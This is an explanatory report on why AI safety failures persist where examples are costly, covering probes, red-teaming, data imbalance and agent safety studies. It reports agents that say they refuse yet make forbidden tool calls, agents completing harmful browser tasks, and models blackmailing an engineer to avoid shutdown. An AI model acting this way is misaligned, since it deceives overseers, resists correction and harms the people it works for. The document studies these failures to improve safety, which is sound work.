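# Safety failures that persist because their training examples are expensive to produce

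## What makes a safety example expensive, and why does it matter?

AI developers try to stop their models from causing harm or helping others cause it, and most of that work relies on examples. They train a large language model, a program that learns from text to answer requests, by showing it many requests together with the responses they want. They test it by putting it in situations and observing what it does. Some of these examples cost far more to produce than others. A language model can write thousands of short harmful requests in an afternoon, while engineers may need weeks to build one realistic test of an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools).

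A costly case is a situation where producing one usable training or test example takes much more money, time, computing or permission than usual. A cheap example is one that a developer can produce in bulk with few resources, typically a short text written by a language model. Developers on a budget may collect many cheap examples and very few costly ones, so their models may keep failing in the costly cases.

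### Four practices and their examples

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests while still helping with harmless ones. Each training example pairs a request with the response the model should give. The training set also needs harmless requests that sound alarming, because a model trained only on harmful ones tends to refuse too much.

Adversarial training uses inputs chosen to make the model fail, so that it stops failing on them. Each example pairs an input that has already made the model fail with the response it should have produced. A person or a program has to find that input first, which adds to the work of producing each example. Once the model has learned from an input, that input no longer makes it fail, so the search has to start again.

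A monitor is a separate system that checks a model's inputs, outputs or internal states and flags harmful use or behaviour. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind wanted monitors in addition to refusal because current methods of training a model to reject harmful requests are not robust enough. Their monitors are probes, small classifiers that turn the model's internal states into a score. The system can step in when the score passes a threshold. Each training example is a piece of text labelled harmful or harmless, and training adjusts the probe until its scores match the labels as closely as possible.

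In red-teaming, people or automated tools deliberately search for inputs or situations in which a system fails. The unit of red-teaming is one attempt, which consists of the setting, what the tester did, what the system did, and a judgement on whether that counts as a failure. Successful attempts are often used in adversarial training, so a situation that the red team never tries may also be missing from the training set.

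Developers combine these practices in the hope that one catches what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence in depth, with safeguards at training, at deployment and in monitoring after release. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* uses the usual picture of it, a stack of Swiss cheese slices whose holes fall in different places. The strategy depends on the layers having different weaknesses. If all four practices lack examples of the same situations, the same failures may get through every layer.

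### Where the cost comes from

Expert time is the most familiar source of expense. A question about growing a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who intends harm, and it takes a virologist to judge whether an answer adds anything dangerous to what textbooks already contain. An hour of the virologist's time may yield only a handful of examples.

Safety examples for agents carry the added cost of building an environment for the agent to work in. To test whether an office assistant leaks confidential mail, engineers need a working mail server, a calendar, files with a believable history, a way to reset everything after each run and a program that checks what the assistant did. Nearly all of the money goes into the first example, and later ones in the same simulated office cost far less. Labs are therefore tempted to run many variations on a few settings, which makes their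 test sets look broader than they are.

Kramár and colleagues found that training probes directly on very long inputs increased the computing needed for training more than tenfold. Some examples also take a long time to produce, however large the budget. If a user's distress builds up over six weeks of conversation, a real record of it takes six weeks to produce.

Labels can be expensive even when the text is free. Kramár and colleagues worked on requests for help with cyberattacks, where harmful prompts closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones. A request to find the weak point in a piece of server code reads the same whether it comes from the server's owner or an intruder, so the right label depends on facts outside the text. Someone has to establish those facts or choose a rule for labeling without them. A wrong label is worse than a missing example because it trains the monitor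 to give the wrong answer.

The last source is the need for permission. Where the dangerous knowledge is a state secret, as with much of nuclear weapon design, only people with clearance may write the question or grade the answer. Legal bans can also restrict testing, and British law on child sexual abuse imagery is a well-documented case. An image model can produce such a picture quickly, but making or possessing one is a crime in Britain even when a machine generated it. A tester who checked a model's safeguards therefore risked committing an offence if they failed, as *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) pointed out. It was published by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such imagery online and has it removed. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) described companies as "legally blocked" from this testing, or at significant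 legal risk if they did it. It added that developers therefore could neither identify when safeguards failed nor verify that a repair had worked.

Offenders ignored the ban. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the foundation counted 199 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2024 and 426 in the same months of 2025. Attackers could thus easily produce examples that a defender could not lawfully make. Cost in this sense always means cost to the lab, and even when that cost is high, others may still be able to bring about the situation easily.

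Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, now lets the Secretary of State create a defence by regulations for people authorised to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The offences covered also include extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), ministers could permit relevant organisations to possess image generators made for abuse, to study what they can do. The defence itself depends on Parliament approving the regulations, which may set conditions, make breaching them a criminal offence, and charge testers fees. The government also planned an expert group to design safeguards against leaks and for researchers' wellbeing. This scheme makes it possible to produce a lawful example, but doing so will still cost much more than producing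 a line of text.

### Costly, rare, harmful and hard to learn

The "tail" is the many situations that are each rare in real use but together make up a noticeable share of that use or of the harm it causes. Discussions of the tail tend to treat four properties as one because they often occur together, but each can occur without the other three. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the research on rare knowledge and describes why rarity leads to difficulty. Each piece of training text slightly changes a model's parameters, and the expected change from a given fact is proportional to how often that fact appears. Updates from common material then overwrite the few that a rare fact produces. In one medical study the survey cites, open-source models failed to predict about 60% of the rare diseases observed, even with the relevant symptoms in the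 prompt.

In one routine task in the simulated office above, the assistant moves a meeting and tells the participants. Users ask for this every day, it harms no one, and models learn it easily. A training example of it is still expensive to produce because someone has to build the simulated office first.

Examples of a rare failure can take almost no effort to produce with suitable tools. Alibaba's Qwen models occasionally fall into endless repetition. This failure is more a nuisance than a danger, and it happens too seldom for ordinary training runs to supply many examples. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team found a direction in the model's internal states that corresponds to repetition and added a multiple of it while the model was writing. This made the model repeat itself on demand, and the team used the results as negative examples in training.

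A blunt request for help hurting someone is harmful but has none of the other properties. Such requests are common enough, a language model can write any number of them, and models easily learn to refuse them.

An input can also be difficult for a model without being harmful, slow to produce or rare in use. Many people in India type their languages in Latin letters, and Badhe and colleagues cite research in which models did consistently worse on such messages than on the same languages in their native scripts, even when the models appeared to have understood what the user meant. Most of these messages are harmless, any speaker can type one in seconds, and they are common in daily use. Even if they are rare in the training text, that does not make them rare in the deployment distribution, which is the range of situations a system meets in real use and how often each occurs.

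It matters whether a case is rare, harmful, difficult or costly because the remedies differ. If a case is rare but its examples are cheap to produce, a developer can make more of them. Harm is a reason to address a case first, but it doesn't affect how much the examples cost. If a case is difficult, a better method may help more than additional examples. The budget is the obstacle only when the examples are costly to produce.

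### The arithmetic of rarity

If a rare event occurs with probability p in each independent draw, a lab needs an average of 1/p draws to see it once and k/p draws to see it k times.

The second rule is that if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that all n trials pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. At any higher failure rate, the chance of at least one failure would be above 95%.

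Suppose a chatbot holds ten million conversations a day and one in 20,000 involves a user in acute crisis (both figures are invented). To test its next model on 300 real crises, the lab needs about 300 × 20,000 = 6 million conversations, which is less than a day's traffic. The expense lies in finding the crises among them. At one minute per conversation, reading all six million would take 100,000 hours, or about fifty years of one person's work. An automatic filter would greatly reduce the reading, but it would mostly pick out crises that resemble the ones its makers already knew about.

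If the new model handles all 300 correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. The service receives 500 crises a day, so this result is compatible with the model mishandling five of them every day. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure, drawn from sixty million conversations.

A lab launching its first chatbot has no user traffic to draw on. If its red team holds 5,000 ordinary conversations, it should expect 0.25 crises on average and has about a 78% chance of seeing none. Testers can act out a crisis, but an acted crisis may differ from a real one in ways that affect how the model responds. The 3/n rule holds only for trials drawn from the situations in question. If a model handles a million machine-written prompts without a failure, the rule bounds its failure rate at three in a million only for prompts of that kind.

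### Three claims to test

The worry about costly cases breaks down into three claims, and each could be false while the ones before it are true.

Training sets lean towards examples that are cheap to produce. A lab could check this by counting its examples of each situation and comparing the counts with that situation's share of real use or of harm. In one documented case, Kramár and colleagues left long inputs out of their probes' training set because of the computing and engineering burden, but used them for testing. They disclosed and justified this choice, and one team's decision does not show that the whole field does the same. An unbalanced training set is also not necessarily harmful. If training on short requests also improves behaviour on long ones (transfer), a set with few long requests may work well.

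Failures concentrate in costly cases, meaning those whose examples are expensive to produce. A fair test of this claim compares failure rates in costly and cheap cases that are about equally rare and difficult, since rarity or difficulty could otherwise explain the gap. But measuring failures in costly cases requires costly test examples. A lab that has none will record no failures in those cases, just as it would if its model were safe. British developers were in that position with abuse imagery, and Badhe and colleagues argue more generally that existing evaluation practices obscure what happens in rare cases. Published failures may mislead in the opposite direction, because researchers look for surprising ones.

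The most demanding claim is that buying the missing examples would remove the failures and that nothing cheaper would. The decision to spend money on examples depends on this claim. The first part is false if a model trained on plenty of the right examples still fails, which would suggest that the cause is the difficulty of the task. The second part is false if transfer from other training, machine-written imitations or a change in the system's design would remove the failures for less money. A lab could therefore have too few of the expensive examples, see real failures in the cases they would cover, and still do better to spend its money on something else.

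## How could cheap examples crowd out costly ones?

Cheap examples crowd out costly ones when they reduce the number of costly examples a lab produces, their influence on the model, or their weight in its tests. A lab may also have few examples of a costly case simply because it never paid for them, and then the gap would be the same without any cheap examples. Most studies don't run the experiment needed to tell these two explanations apart, which holds the costly examples fixed and changes only the number of cheap ones. If removing cheap examples improves performance in the costly cases, the cheap ones were displacing them.

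### The budget

Suppose a machine-written request costs one cent and a training example in a simulated office costs $200 (both figures are invented). A lab that splits $100,000 evenly between them gets five million requests and 250 office examples, a ratio of 20,000 to 1. A manager who judges progress by the number of examples will want to move more of the money to requests, which would make the training set even more uneven.

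A model learns almost nothing new from its five-millionth short request but may still learn a lot from its 251st office example, so the next dollar should go to office examples. A lab that could see this difference would soon shift its spending, so cheap examples keep crowding out expensive ones only if the lab can't see it.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, models a worker who divides effort between two tasks when the employer can measure the results of only one. In the simplest case, the worker finds both tasks equally tiring and cares only about the total effort. On a flat salary, the worker is willing to divide that effort as the employer asks. If the employer adds a bonus for each unit of measured output, only the measured task earns extra pay, so the worker moves all effort to it, however small the bonus is. The employer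 can end up worse off than with no bonus. One of the paper's examples is paying teachers by test scores, which may draw effort away from the curiosity and creative thinking that tests miss. The proposed remedies include weaker bonuses and giving the two tasks to different people.

A safety team can count refused requests the same day, but it may need months to find out whether a new simulated office prevented any leaks. If the same engineers do both jobs and their managers reward visible progress, then on this argument they will neglect the office. This holds only if the two tasks compete for the same time, and sometimes they help each other. A language model that writes the easy requests can also fill the simulated office with believable mail, which reduces the work of building it. Some shortages also have other causes. Badhe and colleagues point out that red-teaming for rare knowledge depends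 on the few people who have it, and cancelling the easy examples would not produce more of those people.

Google DeepMind left long inputs out of its probes' training set because of the cost, and Anthropic relied on chat examples for much of its safety training, as the next section describes. These disclosures show gaps in the training data, but neither shows that cheap examples took money from costly ones. To show that, a lab would have to compare its spending on each kind of example before and after machine-written text became cheap. Without those figures, the case for the budget mechanism rests mainly on the incentive argument.

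### The training loss

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, averaged over all n examples. That average splits into two parts:

L = (n_cheap / n) × L_cheap + (n_costly / n) × L_costly

With the invented budget above, the weights are 0.99995 for the cheap examples and 0.00005 for the costly ones. Early in training, almost every change therefore fits the model to the cheap examples, just as updates from common text overwrite those from rare facts.

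However, the imbalance shrinks as training goes on. Once the model handles the cheap examples well, L_cheap is close to zero and most of the remaining loss comes from the costly ones. A large enough model can fit both kinds perfectly, but what it learned from the costly examples may not work on new cases.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) tested this on three tasks. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds, placing most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. The background is a spurious correlation, a pattern that usually accompanies the right answer without determining it. In CelebA, networks classify celebrities' hair colour, and few of the blond celebrities are men. In MultiNLI, networks classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never"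 usually signal a contradiction. The researchers trained standard networks until they fit the training data, then measured accuracy on new examples, both on average and in the group with the lowest accuracy.

| Task | Training examples | Smallest group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
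| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The same networks were at least 99.9% accurate on the training examples, even in their worst group. They had fitted the rare examples in a way that didn't generalize to new ones.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) looked for such gaps in ten datasets from real applications. A standard model that flagged toxic online comments was 92.2% accurate on average but 56.0% accurate for the demographic group on which it did worst. A tumour detector was 93.2% accurate on tissue slides from the hospitals in its training set and 70.3% accurate on slides from a new hospital. For some datasets, the team also added examples from the test conditions to the training set and kept the test unchanged. In a satellite image task, this raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.3% to 48.6%. Harder test images therefore can't fully explain the low accuracy,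 and the improvement is consistent with a lack of relevant training examples. These results don't show how common such gaps are, because the team left out datasets in which the change from training to test conditions did not hurt performance. Newer work still reports such gaps. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a classifier for the same online comments was right about only 44.0% of the harmless ones that mentioned Black people.

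### Removing common examples

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing displacement in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They randomly discarded CelebA training images until every group was as small as the rarest, blond men, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Large networks trained on all the images, with extra weight on the rare groups, had errors above 60%, and the best result with that method, from a very small network, was 25.6%. Discarding images added no blond men and only removed other people, so the common images must have been doing harm.

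The proposed explanation is that training favours solutions that require less memorising. A network that classifies birds by their background has to memorise only the exceptions, such as the 56 waterbirds on land. If it classifies by the bird itself, it may have to memorise every photograph in which the bird is hard to make out. The more examples the common groups contain, the more memorising the shortcut avoids. In simulations with 3,000 data points, the harm to the rare groups appeared only when the common groups were much larger and the shortcut was more informative than the real feature. With groups of equal size, the largest models did best even on the worst-performing group.

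Cheap safety examples could therefore do harm if they teach a monitor a shortcut that fails on the costly ones. Suppose nearly all the harmful texts in a monitor's training set are short and most of the long ones are harmless. The monitor can score well by treating length as a sign of safety, and a few long harmful texts may not be enough to correct it. If the cheap examples contain no such shortcut, this experiment gives no reason to expect harm from adding more of them.

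*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared discarding common examples with repeating rare ones on a variant of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy started at 37.6%, and repeating rare images until the groups were equal left it at 36.6%. When both methods aimed instead for a calculated uneven mix, repetition reached 54.1% and discarding reached 84.8%. The paper also reports worst-group accuracy of 83.7% for discarding down to equal groups, but an average over all groups of 77.7% in the same test. An average can't be below its lowest value, so one of those two figures must be wrong. The paper also tested 343 different mixes on each of four datasets, and many uneven mixes performed as well as the balanced one. A lab would therefore not need as many $200 examples as cheap ones.

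Examples within the rare group also have to vary. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a test that changed the mix of bird species in the rare group of the Waterbirds dataset. Most existing methods lost accuracy on this test, and one that had done well on the original data fell by about 34.7%.

### Why extra weight may not help

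Multiplying the loss on rare examples makes them count for more without discarding data, but the effect can fade during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The weights changed the predictions early on, but after enough passes through the data, most of the weighted networks behaved like unweighted ones. Removing images of one animal did have a lasting effect.

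In a simplified calculation, a model that gets an example right by a margin m has a loss of roughly e^(−m) on that example. Giving the example a weight w changes the loss to w × e^(−m), which equals e^(−(m − ln w)), so a weight of 256 acts like reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. If the model can fit all its training data, further training keeps increasing the margins, and this fixed reduction matters less and less. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, showed that a broad class of reweighting methods leads large models to nearly the same result as ordinary training.

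Anything that keeps the model from fitting its training data perfectly, such as stopping early or penalising large parameters, can restore the effect of extra weight. With such limits, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues found that extra weight raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell slightly, from 66.4% to 64.8%, but reached 77.7% with a method that keeps shifting weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) re-ran Byrd and Lipton's experiments and broadly confirmed their results, but found that penalising large parameters helped only when the training data were balanced. That is hard to reconcile with the large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA, which are very unbalanced.

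Reweighting may work better in language models than these results suggest. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes through the data to settle, while developers usually stopped after three or four. So a lab that fine-tunes briefly may stop while the weights still affect the model's predictions.

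### Language models

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested how many facts models memorised from invented biographies mixed into ordinary web text. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Above a 30% share, it began to learn them after seeing each one a few hundred times. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing at a 30% share but reached 80% accuracy at 40%.

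The smaller model saw the biographies often enough, so the web text seems to have displaced them. The team proposes that a model of limited size uses its capacity where it lowers the average loss most, so when biographies fall below a certain share of the data, the model uses that capacity on web text instead. Deleting some biographies at random helped, because each remaining one then appeared more often. The necessary share falls as models grow, and today's leading models are far larger than these. Refusing harmful requests also differs from memorising birth dates, since a model can apply one rule to many requests. The experiment shows that a model can learn nothing from examples that make up a small share of its training data, but the thresholds it found don't carry over to safety training.

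In other experiments, the more numerous kind of example did not always prevail. For *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contained a misleading pattern. In one arithmetic set, for instance, every correct answer in the affected examples lay between 1 and 5. Across 162 trained models, accuracy was often lower at 90% than at 10%, but in some set-ups it was about the same or higher.

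*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a toy problem in which balanced training data gave worse results. Small models were trained to copy either the first or the last item of a sequence. With an uneven mix of the two tasks, the models learned one task after the other, and all 100 training runs produced models that worked on new sequences. With an even mix, only 22 did. After further training to refuse one task, models from the even mix were also more likely than those from the uneven mix to refuse the other task by mistake.

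### Examples written by a model

Cheap examples often come from a language model, and training on them is another way to lose rare cases. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die. Someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a two, and then reweights the die to match those ten rolls. The new die will never show a two, and neither will any die modelled on it. The chance of getting no twos in ten fair rolls is (5/6)^10, or about 16%, and the chance of missing a rarer event, such as the user crises in the earlier example, is much higher. A language model assigns some probability to things it has never seen, so it loses rare cases more gradually than the die does.

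*A Tale of Tails* (2024) lists a second cause besides limited samples: a model may be unable to represent the original data exactly. Generation methods add to the problem. *ForTIFAI* (2025) explains that common ones favour likely sequences, so even a perfect model of the data would produce too many typical texts and too few unusual ones.

Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that indiscriminate training on model-generated data makes the tails of the original distribution disappear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that models can avoid this collapse if the synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them, as *Technohybridism* (2026) recounts. Suppose a lab adds nine synthetic batches to one real batch, all the same size, and the synthetic batches lack a certain rare case. That case keeps a tenth of its original share of the data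 if the lab retains the real batch, and disappears from the data if the lab discards it.

Keeping real data protects only the cases that the data contain. A lab that has never recorded a six-week decline in a user's mental state has no real example of one to keep. It can use a language model to write one, which helps if the lab knows that such declines happen and the model can imitate them well enough.

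### The test score

Let u be the share of real use that consists of uncovered cases, the ones for which the lab has too few examples. Overall accuracy A is then a weighted average of accuracy on covered and uncovered cases:

A = (1 − u) × A_covered + u × A_uncovered

Suppose the training examples don't cover 2% of requests, and the system handles 99.6% of covered requests correctly but only 20% of uncovered ones. Its overall accuracy is about 98% (0.98 × 0.996 + 0.02 × 0.20). Out of 100,000 requests, it fails 392 of the 98,000 covered ones and 1,600 of the 2,000 uncovered ones, so about 80% of its failures are on uncovered requests. If each of those failures does ten times as much harm as a failure on a covered request, they cause about 98% of the harm.

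This barely shows in the overall score. Rearranging the formula shows that A_uncovered must be at least 1 − (1 − A)/u. When A is 98% and u is 2%, that minimum is zero, so a system could score 98% overall while failing every uncovered request. Calculating A_uncovered exactly also requires A_covered and u, and estimating u is a separate problem.

A test made from the same cheap source as the training set contains none of the cases that source misses, so the system scores 99.6% no matter how it handles those cases.

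Cheap tests can also hide results that a lab has already paid for. Suppose a test set has 800 cheap items and 200 costly ones, and the system performs on each kind as above, scoring about 84% overall. If the lab adds 99,000 cheap items, the score rises to 99.4% with no change to the system. This is the simplest form of displacement, and the lab can undo it at no cost by reporting separate scores for cheap and costly items.

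Badhe and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where high overall accuracy can mask a consistent failure to detect a rare but aggressive cancer. They add that industry leaderboards rarely break results down by group. The choice of test items can also hide differences between systems. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) notes that the usual tests for language models trained on small amounts of text avoid most rare words. It introduces a test in which a model must prefer a sentence that uses a rare word correctly over one that misuses it. Accuracy across 16 models dropped sharply from frequent to rare words, and the models differed much more on the rare ones. A developer who compared them on common words would have missed most of that difference.

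The test score also affects how the lab spends its budget. A lab that sees a score of 99.4% has little reason to spend $200 on another office example, and if it buys more cheap test items instead, the score will rise again.

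## Does safety training in chat carry over to agents?

A chat example needs only a request and a good reply, while an agent example also needs working tools and an environment, such as the simulated office described earlier. Agent examples also take more work to grade. The harm usually lies in the agent's actions over many steps, and each action may look innocent on its own. The grader therefore has to read the full record of what the agent did to see, for example, that a failed login was one of twenty guesses at a stranger's password.

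Two research projects give an idea of how much work and computing it takes to test agents' safety. For *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested web-browsing agents on 100 harmful tasks. They made 40 imitation websites for 77 of the tasks, correcting drafts written by a language model. The other 23 tasks ran on Google Search or on demonstration sites, and the researchers watched those runs so they could stop an agent before it did lasting damage. For *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) had a language model imitate the tools' replies instead of building the tools. The experiments still took about 400 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), for a test with only 144 tasks.

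Developers could avoid most of these costs if a model that learns to refuse in chat also behaves safely as an agent.

### The same requests in a browser

Each of Kumar and colleagues' tasks has a chat version and a browser version. The browser version keeps the meaning of the chat request and adds only the details an agent needs to act. In one chat task, for example, the user asks for an email that would persuade someone to reveal their social security number. In the browser, the user asks the agent to write that email to a particular address on an imitation webmail page. The harm is in what the agent writes in 47 tasks, and in a series of actions in the other 53, such as repeatedly clicking on an advertisement to defraud the advertiser.

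The researchers gave the tasks to eight leading models of 2024 without trying to trick them. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks in chat and 74% in the browser. The other models' browser rates ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 to 67% for GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Opus (11%) showed the smallest drop in refusals, so giving a model a browser doesn't always lead to a large gap. A language model judged most of the attempts and made mistakes in both directions, but those mistakes would have to be very lopsided to produce GPT-4o's 62-point gap.

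An agent's input is much longer than a typical chat message because it includes the web page and a history of earlier actions. To test whether length alone weakened refusals, Kumar and colleagues put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before each chat request. Only Google's Gemini 1.5 became noticeably less safe. The team also gave the models dummy tools for tasks such as sending email, and the models refused about as often as in plain chat. The team concluded that developers had already included simple tool use in their safety training, but not the full combination of long inputs, tools and repeated actions.

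They proposed two explanations for the gap: refusal training mostly uses short inputs, and it contains few harmful tasks specific to browsers. Both fit the results, but the team trained no models, so it could not show that adding the missing examples would have helped.

Some agents also apologised, said they could not help, and then carried on with the task. The researchers suspected that refusal training had rewarded the words of a refusal rather than the decision to stop.

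### Refusing in words only

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for this contradiction in six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the models simulated tools in six regulated fields, such as pharmaceuticals and finance, and asked them to misuse data. One model looked up clinical data and exported a document with forbidden settings while replying that it had to follow data protection protocols.

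All six models sometimes refused a request but made the forbidden call anyway, even when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) required them to check that an action was authorised. Under that prompt, the researchers counted 219 such cases in about 4,500 misuse attempts, or at most about 5%. This figure leaves out runs in which a model made the forbidden call without refusing. Changing the wording of the system prompt changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points in the most robust model and by 57 in the most sensitive one.

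Cartagena and Teixeira also tried a layer of software that blocks forbidden calls and removes personal data from what the tools return. It reduced leaks in all six models, although the models attempted forbidden calls just as often. This kind of safeguard needs no training examples, but someone has to list the forbidden calls in advance.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the gap more directly in five open-weight models, which anyone can download. They wrote each harmful request in a chat version and in versions for a model with tools. They then took only the requests that a model had refused in chat and calculated how many led to a forbidden tool call:

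D = (chat refusals followed by a forbidden call in the tool version) / (all chat refusals)

A model that rarely refuses in chat can't raise or lower D for that reason alone.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | D, with ordinary tool prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

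Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks because the model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

These results seem to conflict with the dummy-tool test, in which tools alone made little difference. One likely reason is that Gupta and colleagues' tool prompts include the tools' names and a request to use them, so the wording changes along with the tools. The tests also used different models, and these five are smaller and older than today's leading ones.

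Adding a few sentences of safety instructions to the system prompt reduced D from 37% to 11% in Llama and from 25% to 3% in Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen. Llama and Gemma could therefore already identify many of these requests as ones to refuse, and the instructions mainly prompted them to use that ability.

In each model, the team also found a direction in the internal states that separates harmful from harmless chat requests, and measured how active it was just before the model answered. In four of the five models, it was less active when tools were available. Lower activity also predicted unsafe calls. In a random pair of one unsafe and one safe run, the unsafe run had the lower activity 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. But the lower activity explains only part of the gap. Restoring the activity to its chat level prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in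 most models, and usually did so by stopping the model from using tools at all.

### Training for skill can weaken refusals

Developers also train agents to do their work better, usually on records of harmless tasks that an agent completed. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training affects safety by fine-tuning five models on harmless programming tasks and comparing them before and after.

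| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

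The agents may have completed more harmful tasks partly because they became more skilled. The Llama result avoids this problem because Llama's success on harmless tasks did not change, yet it completed far more harmful tasks and refused far fewer.

The refusal results were less consistent for web browsing. All three models tested completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but only Llama's refusal rate fell, from 26.0% to 6.9%. GLM's stayed at 4.1% and Qwen's rose from 2.7% to 11.0%. GLM and Qwen rarely refused even before fine-tuning, so their rates had little room to fall.

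The first words of the replies suggest a cause. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals in the web test began with "I cannot". When a user asked the fine-tuned version to buy cocaine, it assigned a 99% probability to starting its reply with the symbol that introduces an action. None of the harmless training records calls for a refusal, so the model may have learned that an agent's reply always starts with an action. If so, this is a shortcut of the kind the previous section described, and more harmless records would strengthen it.

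Forcing the fine-tuned Llama to begin with "I can't" made it refuse every harmful web task but cut its success on harmless ones from 22.4% to 10.3%. The researchers then used a language model to find a better opening sentence, which raised refusals by an average of 66.2% on web tasks and 44.6% on programming tasks, while success on harmless tasks fell by only 1.8%. Choosing the sentence required a small set of test tasks but no further training of the agent.

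Plaut studied a different kind of safety, in which most requests are legitimate but need care. In one of the 144 tasks, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without giving the new dose. A safe agent would ask for the dose, but one of the tested models guessed. A language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety from the start, between 1.2 and 1.8 according to one of the two evaluators, because they usually acted at the first opportunity. Plaut had expected the models to start out safe and become unsafe with further training. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.6 on the same test, so poor safety scores are not inevitable for agents.

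Four of the open-weight models then received safety training on half of the tasks, followed by training for helpfulness alone. Plaut calculated how much of the safety gain remained on the other half:

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

S_both is the safety score after both kinds of training, S_safe the score after safety training alone, and S_help the score after helpfulness training alone. A value of 0 means the helpfulness training removed the whole safety gain, and 1 means it removed none of it. The average was 0.84.

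One possible reason that safety training lasted better in Plaut's models than in Hahm and colleagues', which lost refusals, is that Plaut's models had learned safety as agents, whereas the others had learned it mainly in chat. If so, agent examples give more durable protection as well as better coverage. But the two studies also used different training methods and definitions of safety, and no one has varied only the setting of the safety training. Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo much of the safety training. The safer models were also less helpful, and training for both goals at once did not remove this trade-off.

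### What Claude 4's safety training lacked

The studies so far tested models from the outside or retrained small ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, could compare a failure with its own training data. In 2025 it reported that, in invented scenarios, models from several companies sometimes harmed the people they worked for, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Researchers call this agentic misalignment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause in Claude 4 and changed the training of later models.

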